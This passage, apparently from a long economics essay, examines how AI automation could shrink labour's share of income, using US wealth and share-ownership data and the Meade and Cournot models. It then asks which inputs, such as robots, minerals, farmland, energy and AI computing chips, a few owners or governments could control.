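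This version produces much less inequality at the top than the United States has. When Moll and colleagues added risky investments to the model, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 accounted for about 75 per cent of the increase in top-end income inequality that other researchers estimated. Real wages also fell in the model in the lower and middle parts of the distribution. They also found in the data that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although the return on safe government bonds fell.

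The 75 per cent figure is probably too high. Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation in their model to reproduce the fall in the labour share since 1980, and if some of that fall had other causes, automation explains less of the inequality too. They still usefully correct Meade, whose formula held the ownership of property fixed and changed only how much income came from it. They find that the effect of this change in income is small compared with that of the growing concentration of ownership.

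### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers and few machines, so importing equipment and methods developed elsewhere could make their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this, because the equipment would run without workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital its people owned at the start.

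Owners might still put robots in poor countries, since a factory without workers can be built almost anywhere. This would raise those countries' measured output, but the profits would belong to the owners, who might live elsewhere. People in a poor country would gain only if they owned part of the factory or the land under it, or if their government taxed it.

Countries with valuable natural resources would have something to sell. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5 per cent of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil field, they could not soon become rich from them. They often don't own the resources within their own borders. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for instance.

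### A falling share and falling wages

Economic growth can make up for a smaller labour share, but it might have to be very fast. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) starts from an economy in which, without AI, output per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and labour would receive 60 per cent of output. If AI cut the labour share to 30 per cent within ten years, output per person would have to grow by 7.2 per cent a year for workers to earn as much as they do today, and by 9.3 per cent for them to earn as much as they would have without AI.

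No rich country has sustained growth like that. People who expect the labour share to collapse usually also expect AI to speed up growth enormously, and if they are right about both, wages might well rise. Workers would do worst if they were quickly replaced by machines that were only slightly better or cheaper, because the labour share would then fall with little increase in output.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, propose that there is a labour share at which wages are highest. While the actual share is above that level, automation raises wages even as it reduces workers' share of total income. Once the share is below it, more automation lowers wages. They estimate that the share is still above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, and they attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour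 share. If they are right, further automation should raise wages for a while, but full automation could take the labour share far below the level that is best for wages.

Wages could be high even then, Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He compares humans to Italians and robots to everybody else. Non-Italians collectively earn far more than Italians, but Italians earn more than they would if they were alone in the world, because they can trade. Unless robots were better than people at everything by exactly the same proportion, people would still have something worth selling. Trammell thinks wages could also fall to zero.

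### Tasks that only people can do

Machines might never be able to do some necessary tasks. Suppose a product needs two steps that each cost £50, one done by machines and the other by a person. If the machine step becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls from £100 to £50.50, and labour's share of it rises from 50 to 99 per cent. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Trammell and Patel agree that the labour share could rise if AI left even a few such bottlenecks.

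But if nearly all the cost of a product lay in one human task, inventors could make a fortune by automating it, and the reward would grow as wages rose. The Baumol effect could therefore keep wages high for a long time on the way to full automation, but it would be permanent only for tasks that no machine could do at any price.

Some services might qualify because customers want a person to provide them. People pay to watch humans play chess although computers play it better. This could matter a great deal even if people cared only a little about human service, as Trammell explains with an invented consumer whose satisfaction is

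10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Machine-made goods can give this person up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services no more than one. But the supply of human services is fixed, say at 1, and machine-made goods keep getting more plentiful. When K is 1, this person spends 91 per cent of their money on machine-made goods. When K is 5 the figure is 48 per cent, and when K is 10 it is about 1 per cent. By then they have nearly all the satisfaction that goods can provide, so goods are almost free and the money goes on concerts.

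Ordinary models of automation tend to leave out this possibility because they combine everything people buy into a single product called output. Trammell thinks the labour share would eventually approach zero anyway, for several reasons. People could spend their money on other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. In some areas, such as lawsuits, advertising and war, success depends on having more than a rival, so nobody ever has enough. Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people would not go back to travelling by horse even if it were free, and a concert might similarly lose its audience to better entertainment that machines had invented.

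His most important reason is that people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually own enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. Singing still accounts for almost none of the economy today, because people can now buy cars and telephones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soft-drink sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today, although no other drink is exactly like it, because rivals brought out hundreds of new drinks and customers liked enough of them.

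Trammell also describes some direct evidence, from the economist Joachim Hubmer's research on 362 categories of goods in the United States. Richer people spend more of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to make, which should have raised labour's share of income as the country got richer. That share fell instead, because businesses found new uses for capital faster than people shifted their spending towards labour-intensive goods.

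These are reasons to doubt that human service would keep the labour share high, but they aren't proof. The Mongolian example is weaker than it looks, because people had to make the cars and telephones, so workers earned wages from them whether or not buyers wanted a human touch. Nobody has seen what people buy when a human touch is the only thing labour can add.

Demand for human service could also keep the labour share up without helping most workers, if the money went to a few star performers. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of the economy, and wages in the sector equal less than 0.6 per cent of the economy. If the sector grew to dominate the economy and still paid most of its money to stars, most people would be no better off than if the labour share had fallen. Everyone else would depend on the services that people with money wanted, like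 Ricardo's servants and Meade's butlers.

### Would owners stop accumulating?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share but denies that it would therefore reach 100 per cent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he argues that the labour share can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital grows without limit. He thinks that Trammell and Patel went straight from easy substitution between capital and labour to an extreme case, skipping outcomes in which owners receive 60 or 80 per cent of income and labour still matters.

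He argues that savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for waiting, and that a machine must also earn enough to cover its loss of value. If one more machine would earn less than the two combined, nobody will pay for it and accumulation stops.

This makes the 83 per cent in the table hard to reach. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its output and receives a third of its income, so that it earns about 11 per cent a year before depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker would reduce this return to 4.4 per cent. If machines lost 5 per cent of their value each year and savers wanted a 3 per cent return after depreciation, owners would stop adding capital once they had about three times as much per worker as at the start, and their share of income would be 46 per cent. Even with such easy substitution, owners would want a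 hundredfold increase only if machines became cheaper or more productive.

Trammell and Patel expect this because they imagine robot factories that can copy themselves, and returns many times higher than 5 per cent. Albrecht replies that rapid progress also makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year, enough to pay for itself in about three years. This has to remain true for ever, however many machines there already are.

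I think Albrecht makes too much of obsolescence. A worn-out machine produces less, but an obsolete one usually works as well as before. It has lost value because the same money now buys a better machine, so the same savings also buy more productive capacity each year. Obsolescence can therefore hurt individual investors without stopping total capacity from growing. If progress slowed, obsolescence would slow too.

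He is also not quite right that perfect substitution would make labour worthless regardless of how much capital there was. In the last row of the table, the wage stays the same, and the labour share becomes small only because capital has grown. So both of the ways he describes for the labour share to reach zero depend on how far capital can grow, which nobody can yet estimate for a fully automated economy.

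Albrecht suggests that a shortage of land could stop this growth, and eventually it might. If robots needed more sites, ore and sunlight than were available, the owners of these resources could charge higher rents, and robot owners would earn less. Income would move from one group of owners to another, and none of it would return to workers. Trammell and Patel expect owners of natural resources to keep receiving a small share of income for a long time, and to receive nearly all of it if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. Real wages might even fall, since food would cost more if robot owners outbid farmers for land.

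Albrecht gives good reasons to doubt that capital's share of income would reach 100 per cent, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it would reach 80. The difference matters for wages, but less for the concern about owners, who would still receive 80 per cent of all income, up from a third.

### The labour share in the United States

American workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary figure, due to be revised on 8 December, is the lowest since the series began in 1947. It covers businesses other than farms, which produce about 76 per cent of the country's output, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households. Workers' pay includes benefits and employers' contributions to them. Self-employed people earn a mix of pay for work and profit, so the bureau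 assumes that their hourly pay for work is the same as that of employees in the same sector.

The 53.0 per cent is the lowest share in the revised series. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, but the government revised its national accounts at the end of that month, so the difference does not show a rise.

A different measure gives a lower number. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This measure covers the whole economy and does not count any self-employed earnings as pay. Comparing 49.6 per cent with an older figure from the business series would exaggerate the decline.

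The decline is large even within one series. The business figure fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Most of the fall happened well before companies had any use for modern AI, and the share had mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions, the movement of factories abroad and, more recently, automation among the causes. Some economists doubt that the decline is real. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one speaker cites research in which the fall disappears once the accounting rules are held constant.

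The latest drop also has a more ordinary explanation. Over the year to the third quarter, labour costs per unit of output rose by 2.4 per cent while the prices businesses received for their output rose by 4.1 per cent, which lowers the labour share by nearly a percentage point. Much of the price increase came in the second quarter. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes inflation that spring and summer as oil-driven. Hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices still rose by 1 per cent over the year, even though workers' share fell.

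Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low mostly came from a decade of older automation and cost-cutting. He also said the share could fall below 50 per cent, since AI is concentrating gains in a small number of firms. Some early studies do find that AI has an effect. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* cites one from 2026 in which AI reduced labour's share of income.

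If AI were already replacing workers throughout the economy, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It has risen by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the 2010s but the same as the average since 1947.

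## Who owns productive capital now?

If automation raised capital's share of income, the extra income would go first to the people who already owned capital. The most detailed figures on who they are come from the US Federal Reserve, which estimates household wealth by group every quarter. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that the richest 1 per cent's share in the second quarter of 2026 was the highest since the series began in 1989. The bottom half of households held 2.3 per cent of household wealth. On average, a household in the top group was about 700 times as rich as one in the bottom half.

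These figures count everything people own, including their homes, minus what they owe. Company shares are closer to the productive capital an automated economy would depend on, and fewer people own them. Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* that the top tenth owns 88 per cent of stocks and mutual funds outside pensions and retirement accounts, and about 82 per cent with retirement accounts included.

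| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all wealth | Share of stocks and funds outside retirement accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Stock ownership is concentrated even within the top 1 per cent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the richest 0.1 per cent, about 137,000 households, own $16.2 trillion in stocks and funds. The rest of the top 1 per cent, with nine times as many households, own $16.7 trillion. The richest 0.1 per cent therefore own about a quarter of all the stock in the right-hand column.

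### Checking the Gini coefficients

Trammell and Patel used a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for American wealth, where 0 would mean perfect equality. The coefficient would be 0.75 if all households within each row of the table were equally rich, but they differ a great deal, so the true figure must be higher, perhaps around 0.8. Trammell and Patel first gave 0.83, which may have been more accurate, but replaced it after the source, a report by the bank UBS, went offline.

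They estimated a coefficient well over 0.9 for shares, using 2023 data in which the richest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent of them. The newer figures in the table give a minimum of 0.88, and counting the differences within each row would probably raise the coefficient to about 0.9. So their estimate still looks roughly right for shares outside retirement accounts, although including those accounts would lower it.

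The quarterly figures are less exact than their decimal places suggest. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, the Federal Reserve surveys households only every three years, then estimates the quarters in between and projects forward from the latest survey. It published the second-quarter figures in September 2026, before the results of the 2025 survey came out, so they presumably rest on a projection from the 2022 survey. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the accounts also assume every group holds the same mix of stocks, so they cannot show whether the very rich own more of the AI companies.

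Measured wealth concentration also depends on share prices. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the 2000 peak of the internet boom. Shareholders become richer on paper when share prices rise, even if no machines are added. A crash would make wealth look more equal, but nobody else would gain a claim on the machines. Part of the recent concentration therefore reflects what investors expect AI to earn. Zwick thinks the widening gap among the rich may come from particular economic shocks and may not last.

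Income inequality in the United States, by contrast, has recently decreased slightly, according to the Federal Reserve's survey report *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). The median family's income rose by 7 per cent after inflation between the two surveys, while average income fell by 6 per cent. Incomes can become more equal while wealth becomes more concentrated because most families still live mainly on wages.

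### Families with a house and no shares

Trammell and Patel wrote that 42 per cent of Americans had no shares in 2022, and that this number had been falling. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that the proportion of families with no stock, even through funds or retirement accounts, has since risen from 42 to 44 per cent. Families that own shares often own few. Among those that hold shares directly, the median holding is $30,000 and the average is $524,300.

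About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel doubt the value of ordinary houses after automation. Houses are useless for making robots, and a trillionaire who might bid for a famous beach would not want a bungalow outside Kansas City. The land under the bungalow is worth little by itself. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers mostly pay for a building that slowly wears out and for being near other people, and living near a city would presumably be worth less if it no longer led to a job.

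A house would still save its owner from paying rent, which would matter a great deal to somebody without wages. But many owners pay a mortgage out of their wages. Debt also magnifies losses. If a family owes $300,000 on a $400,000 house and the price falls by a tenth, it loses 40 per cent of its stake. The bottom half of American households held 4.1 per cent of the country's wealth in 1992 and less than 1 per cent after the housing crash of the late 2000s.

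Some wealth inequality is due to age. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest in the United States, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), while the youngest families have become poorer since the previous survey. A 25-year-old nurse with student debts and a retired 75-year-old nurse with savings may be living much the same life fifty years apart. The gap between them is less troubling today because the younger nurse can expect to save, but under full automation she would have to wait for an inheritance. Trammell and Patel point out that if people also lived much longer, they might be far richer in their last two or three decades than earlier in life, unless their parents passed on wealth sooner.

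### Meade's formula with American figures

Meade's formula, i = p(1 − q) + lq, shows roughly what this pattern of ownership would mean for incomes if the labour share fell. Let p be the wealthiest tenth's share of property income. If all wealth earns the same return, p is 68.9 per cent, the group's share of wealth. The labour share q is 53 per cent, the latest figure for American business. The group's share of earnings, l, is harder to pin down, because the wealthiest people are not always the best paid. A reasonable assumption is 30 per cent, slightly more than Meade's figures imply for the top tenth in Britain in 1959. The wealthiest tenth then receives

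0.689 × 47 + 0.30 × 53 = 48 per cent of all income.

If the labour share halved to 26.5 per cent and nothing else changed, the result would be 59 per cent. The other rows show the result if property income were as concentrated as share ownership, with and without retirement accounts.

| Top tenth's share of property income | Its share of all income at a labour share of 53% | At 26.5% | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|
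| 68.9% (all wealth) | 48% | 59% | 69% |
| 82% (shares, with retirement accounts) | 54% | 68% | 82% |
| 88% (shares, without them) | 57% | 73% | 88% |

The calculation leaves out taxes and benefits. It assumes that American households own all American capital and nothing abroad, and that the labour share in the whole economy is the same as in business. It also counts money spent replacing worn-out machines as owners' income, so it somewhat overstates what owners could spend. Changing the guess for earnings has a limited effect. If l is between 20 and 40 per cent, the first row's present figure is between 43 and 54 per cent, and its figure at half the labour share is between 56 and 61 per cent.

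The first row probably understates the change. The business figures exclude the benefit people get from living in their own homes, so company ownership is a better guide than total wealth to who receives the profits. Property income may also be more concentrated than property itself, as it was in Meade's Britain. But business profits include those of small firms and private landlords, whose owners are not all rich, so the answer most likely lies between the first two rows.

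The poorer half of households would fare much worse than these figures suggest. If it receives 25 per cent of all earnings, and property income in proportion to its 2.3 per cent of wealth, it now gets about 14 per cent of total income, almost all of it from work. If the labour share halved, it would get about 8 per cent, and total income would have to grow by 72 per cent to keep the group's income from falling. If the labour share fell to zero, it would get 2.3 per cent.

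### Companies that small savers cannot buy

Figures on share ownership cover only part of business. Trammell and Patel estimate that private companies grew from 8 per cent of corporate capital in 2000 to 19 per cent. They compare the value of closely held shares with the assets of non-financial corporations, so their estimate can rise either because private companies own more productive capital or because investors value the same companies more highly. This makes it weaker evidence than a count of factories or data centres, but the increase is plausible because companies used to need the stock market to raise very large sums, and many can now raise them privately.

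Trammell and Patel expect great inequality to reinforce this. A company accepts the cost of listing its shares to reach a much larger pool of money. If a few people held nearly all the money, the company could raise it from them without listing. When the essay came out at the end of 2025, an American could not put retirement savings directly into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it. Small savers could still invest indirectly in some AI developers, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which owned part of OpenAI.

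Savers who cannot invest in AI developers may also lose less than it seems. Trammell and Patel note that, in the past, most of the gains from a new technology went to people other than its developers. Railways made more money for people who could now ship their goods cheaply than for railway owners. If AI follows the same pattern, shares in a broad range of ordinary companies could be a good stake in automation, and the 44 per cent of families who own no shares would miss out on more than those who own shares but cannot invest in a start-up.

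### Income without votes

A share normally gives its owner part of the profits and a vote for the directors, who exercise what Hart called residual control over the company's assets. Most small shareholders get only the income. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as 500 large American firms, and the fund's manager usually casts the votes. A pension fund's trustees, or the managers they hire, vote on behalf of its members. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, together vote at least a fifth of the shares in a typical large American company, though they have begun to let some clients choose how to vote. A country could therefore spread the income from capital quite widely through pensions while a few dozen people made most of the decisions.

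Founders, by contrast, often have a much larger share of the votes than of the profits. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 13 carry ten votes each while the other 87 carry one each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 per cent. With shares like these, a founder who owns more than about 9.1 per cent of the company has a majority. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta and around 13 per cent of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin used the same kind of share to keep just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google. Microsoft and Nvidia give every share one vote.

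Some AI developers have deliberately separated control from profit. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit foundation took about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so selling more shares dilutes its claim on profits without necessarily weakening its control. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights.

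These structures may stop investors from putting profit ahead of everything else, but they still leave the decisions with very few people. At the time of OpenAI's reorganisation, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, which makes it hard to see the foundation as an independent check on the company. Selling shares to the public would not necessarily give more people a say. The founders of Google and Facebook (now Meta) kept their extra votes when the companies listed in 2004 and 2012 respectively. A listing lets ordinary savers share in future profits, though usually after much of the early growth, and their influence depends on the voting rights attached to the shares on offer.

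### Ownership between countries

Wealth is even more concentrated worldwide than in the United States. The World Inequality Database, which Piketty and other economists run, estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half about 2 per cent. Within countries, the top tenth's share ranges from around 60 per cent in France to around 85 per cent in South Africa.

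Foreigners own much of the natural wealth of poor countries, and this would matter more once mines and factories ran without workers. For example, a mine half owned by foreigners might sell ore for 100 a year, pay 40 in wages and make a profit of 60. The foreign owners would receive 30, and 70 would stay in the country. If machines replaced all the miners and output stayed the same, the profit would rise to 100 and the foreign owners would receive 50. The country would keep 50 instead of 70, and all of it would go to the local owners unless the government took a royalty.

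Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, puts this leakage into a model of a whole economy. Households' return on their wealth, R, is

R = r + θ × (A/K)

where r is the ordinary return on capital, A is the extra profit from automation, K is the capital stock and θ is the part of that profit that belongs to households in the country. If capital is worth 100, r is 5 per cent and automation brings in another 4, households earn 9 per cent when θ is 1 and 6 per cent when it is a quarter. The rest goes to owners abroad.

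In one of Bayraktar's scenarios, ownership is concentrated and automation leaves households consuming less than they would have without it, while in another, ownership is broader and they consume more. A rough comparison with current data places the United States near the boundary between the two. But the scenario with broader ownership also assumes faster productivity growth and machines that become obsolete more slowly, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of ownership. The effect of θ alone is easier to see in a country where foreigners own all the automated firms. There, θ would be zero, and local savers would earn the same 5 per cent as before, however profitable the machines became.

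## Which inputs could a few owners control, and what terms could they set?

Owners can set harsh terms only where they have market power, however rich they become. Market power depends on how much of the same input other people own and how quickly they could produce more.

### One seller or many

Suppose demand for a good is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units people buy, and each unit costs 10 to make. If many firms compete, the price falls to 10 and people buy 90 units. A monopolist has to lower the price of every unit to sell one more, so an extra unit adds only 100 − 2Q to its revenue. It makes the most profit by producing until this equals the cost of 10, which means selling 45 units at a price of 55.

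Now automation cuts the cost from 10 to 2. With many firms, the price also falls to 2, and people buy 98 units. The monopolist solves 100 − 2Q = 2, sells 49 units and charges 51. The price falls by 80 per cent under competition but by only 7 per cent under monopoly, and the monopolist's profit rises from 2,025 to 2,401. If machines made the good at no cost, the monopolist would still charge 50.

Many markets have only a few sellers. In a model that the French mathematician Augustin Cournot published in 1838, n identical firms each choose how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. If each unit costs c to make and demand falls linearly with price, reaching zero at a price of 100, the market price is (100 + nc)/(n + 1).

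| Sellers | Price at a cost of 10 | Price at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 51 |
| 2 | 40 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 28 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Very many | 10 | 2 |

With four sellers, automation lowers the price by almost a quarter, but cost falls further, so the price goes from 2.8 times cost to nearly 11 times cost. The number of sellers is only a rough guide to the price. Two firms selling the same thing could undercut each other until the price fell to cost, while ten firms that secretly agreed on a price could charge 51.

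### Personal prices, tying and refusal

A monopolist that knew the most each buyer would pay could charge exactly that, which economists call perfect price discrimination. In the example with a cost of 2, it would sell 98 units, as many as competing firms would, and its profit would double to 4,802. Buyers would get the goods but gain nothing from the trade. A milder form can help poor customers, as when drug companies charge less in poor countries. To charge different prices, the seller must be able to stop customers who pay less from reselling to those who would pay more, which is easier with a service such as AI than with bread.

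A seller can also make customers buy a second product to get the first, which lawyers call tying. For example, the maker of a farm robot could sell it cheaply and insist on doing all the repairs. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker John Deere over similar conduct in January 2025, alleging that it denied farmers and independent mechanics the software that many repairs require.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries about firms that come to depend on AI. Suppose a firm pays its accountants £4 million a year, and an AI company offers to do their work for £500,000. Once the accountants have gone, the AI company could raise its price to nearly £4 million before the firm would want to hire people again. This is Hart's hold-up problem, and the remedy is a second supplier. If another AI company offered to do the work for £600,000, the first could charge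 little more than that.

Carvalho also thinks that AI companies could punish people or firms they disliked by refusing to serve them. They might also secretly give them worse service, which would be hard for the customer to prove. An owner who cares only about profit has little reason to refuse a paying customer, but might still refuse one to weaken a competitor, avoid legal trouble or please a government.

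### Factories and robots

It would be hard for anyone to corner the market for industrial robots. Factories installed 542,000 of them in 2024, more than half in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many companies make robots, including Fanuc and Yaskawa in Japan, KUKA in Germany and a growing number of Chinese firms. A competitor could set up another assembly line in a year or two, or sooner if robots did the building.

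Production of some robot parts is highly concentrated. Robot joints need strong magnets, and China makes more than 90 per cent of the best kind. They also need precision gears, a market that a few Japanese companies have long dominated. If most robots ran on software from one or two AI developers, those developers could have market power over robots they did not make.

As long as people can do the work, their wages limit what a robot owner can charge. That limit would remain after full automation, but it might be far above the cost of using a robot. Governments can also give orders to factories within their borders. In March 2020, the United States used a law from the Korean War to order General Motors to make ventilators.

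### Mines

The share of world output that comes from a single country varies widely between minerals. According to the US Geological Survey, Chile, the largest copper producer, mined less than a quarter of the world's copper in 2024. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined about three-quarters of the cobalt, and China mined around 70 per cent of the rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets. China also produced almost all of the gallium, which is used in some computer chips. It refines around 90 per cent of rare earths, so a mine elsewhere may still have to send its ore there.

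Large mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to the International Energy Agency. Robots could shorten construction, but perhaps not the search for ore or the wait for permits. China produced about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths when it restricted exports in 2010. Prices rose several-fold, and mines opened in Australia and reopened in California, but China still has most of the market.

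Congo's cobalt policy is a real example of the monopolist's calculation. Cobalt was cheap in early 2025 because mines were producing too much. In February the government stopped all exports, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas, which for 2026 and 2027 allow less than half of what the country mined in 2024. The price more than doubled during 2025. Foreign companies own most of the large mines, but the state decided how much they could sell.

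But many electric cars already used batteries made with iron and phosphate instead of cobalt, and a high cobalt price encourages other manufacturers to switch. Similarly, aluminium can replace copper in power lines. Control over a mineral is therefore most valuable in the first few years, before buyers redesign their products.

### Farms

Farmland is much harder for a few owners to control. American farms covered 880 million acres in the 2022 agricultural census. Bill Gates, often described as the country's largest private owner of farmland, has about 270,000 acres, or 0.03 per cent of that area. Worldwide, the largest 1 per cent of farms cover about 70 per cent of farmland, but there are about six million of them. Farmers can also change crops within a season, and people can eat rice if wheat is expensive.

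A few companies do have a strong position in meatpacking and seeds. Four meatpackers slaughter about 85 per cent of America's grain-fed cattle, and Bayer and Corteva sell more than half of the country's maize, soya and cotton seed. Someone who wanted power over food would do better to buy slaughterhouses and seed patents than farmland. But others could build replacement slaughterhouses in a few years, whereas nobody can add much good land.

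States have more power over food than any landowner. In July 2023 India, which supplied about 40 per cent of the world's rice exports, banned exports of ordinary white rice to keep prices down at home. Indian farmers and foreign buyers were willing to trade, but the government kept the ban for more than a year.

### Energy

Anyone with a roof can collect sunlight, and thousands of companies generate electricity, but most homes are connected to only one set of wires. A second grid would be wasteful, so governments usually let one company run the wires, and they regulate its prices. Adding generation is also slow. In the United States, a typical power project completed in 2023 was finished nearly five years after its developer requested a grid connection. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines.

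China has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels. This gives it less leverage than a gas exporter has, because solar panels keep working for decades after they are sold. A country that lost access to Chinese panels would have trouble expanding its electricity supply, but its existing supply would not fall.

Governments already tell the owners of power plants what to do. In May 2025, the US Department of Energy ordered the owner of a coal plant in Michigan to keep it running because of a possible electricity shortage. The owner had planned to close it a few days later to save money.

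### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. The estimates compare chips by their rated speed, which does not always match how useful they are in practice.

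The companies with the best-known models own few of these chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their capacity from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world total of about 20 million, so these developers used roughly 30 per cent of the total.

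A developer can grow quickly if somebody will rent it computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity increased about 17-fold in two years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, built its own data centres so fast that it now rents some of them to Anthropic and Google. But all of these companies depend on a much smaller group of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A new chip factory takes several years to build, and nobody has yet copied ASML's machines commercially.

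Buyers have reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips. Google's own chips make up almost four-fifths of its computing capacity. Nvidia also depends on its customers, since the largest four or five have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI (2026). A company that can take a tenth of a supplier's sales elsewhere has some bargaining power, unlike a person who wants to rent a single chip.

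The American government can give orders to the five big owners and to Nvidia, the Dutch government decides where ASML may send its machines, and Taiwan has authority over most of TSMC's factories. A country with none of these companies can tax or regulate data centres within its borders, but it cannot make anyone send it chips.

### Present cases of refusal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, on the grounds that they could help the Chinese military. In 2025 it extended the rules to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Official exports of the H20 paused, even though Nvidia wanted to sell it and Chinese companies wanted to buy it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

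The controls have partly worked. China's share of world capacity has fallen, and although smugglers may have brought in over 100,000 chips in 2024, that is far fewer than the millions American companies own. But refusing to sell to a large customer gives other companies a reason to replace the seller, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

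China used its position in rare earths in a similar way. In April 2025, soon after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, citing national security. Within weeks, some foreign car factories had to stop production because they lacked parts that make up a tiny fraction of a car's price. The cost of an input is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its owner can do by withholding it.

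AI developers have also chosen their customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected companies and organisations, explaining that the model was so good at finding software flaws that defenders needed time to fix them before attackers had similar tools. Its reason was more commercial in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The cut was inconvenient for Windsurf, but the company could keep operating because it could still offer its customers other developers' models.

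Governments made the decisions about chips and rare earths, and for chips they overruled an owner who wanted to sell. Only the AI developer chose for itself. The result may be the same for a buyer, but the remedy differs because no court in the buyer's country can order a foreign government to approve a licence.

### Would AI favour central ownership?

These figures describe industries that people still run. AI might make companies larger, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning, which was that much of the knowledge an economy needs belongs to people on the spot and cannot reach a central planner. A shopkeeper, for example, might know which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Sales data and machine learning can now give a distant head office much of that knowledge.

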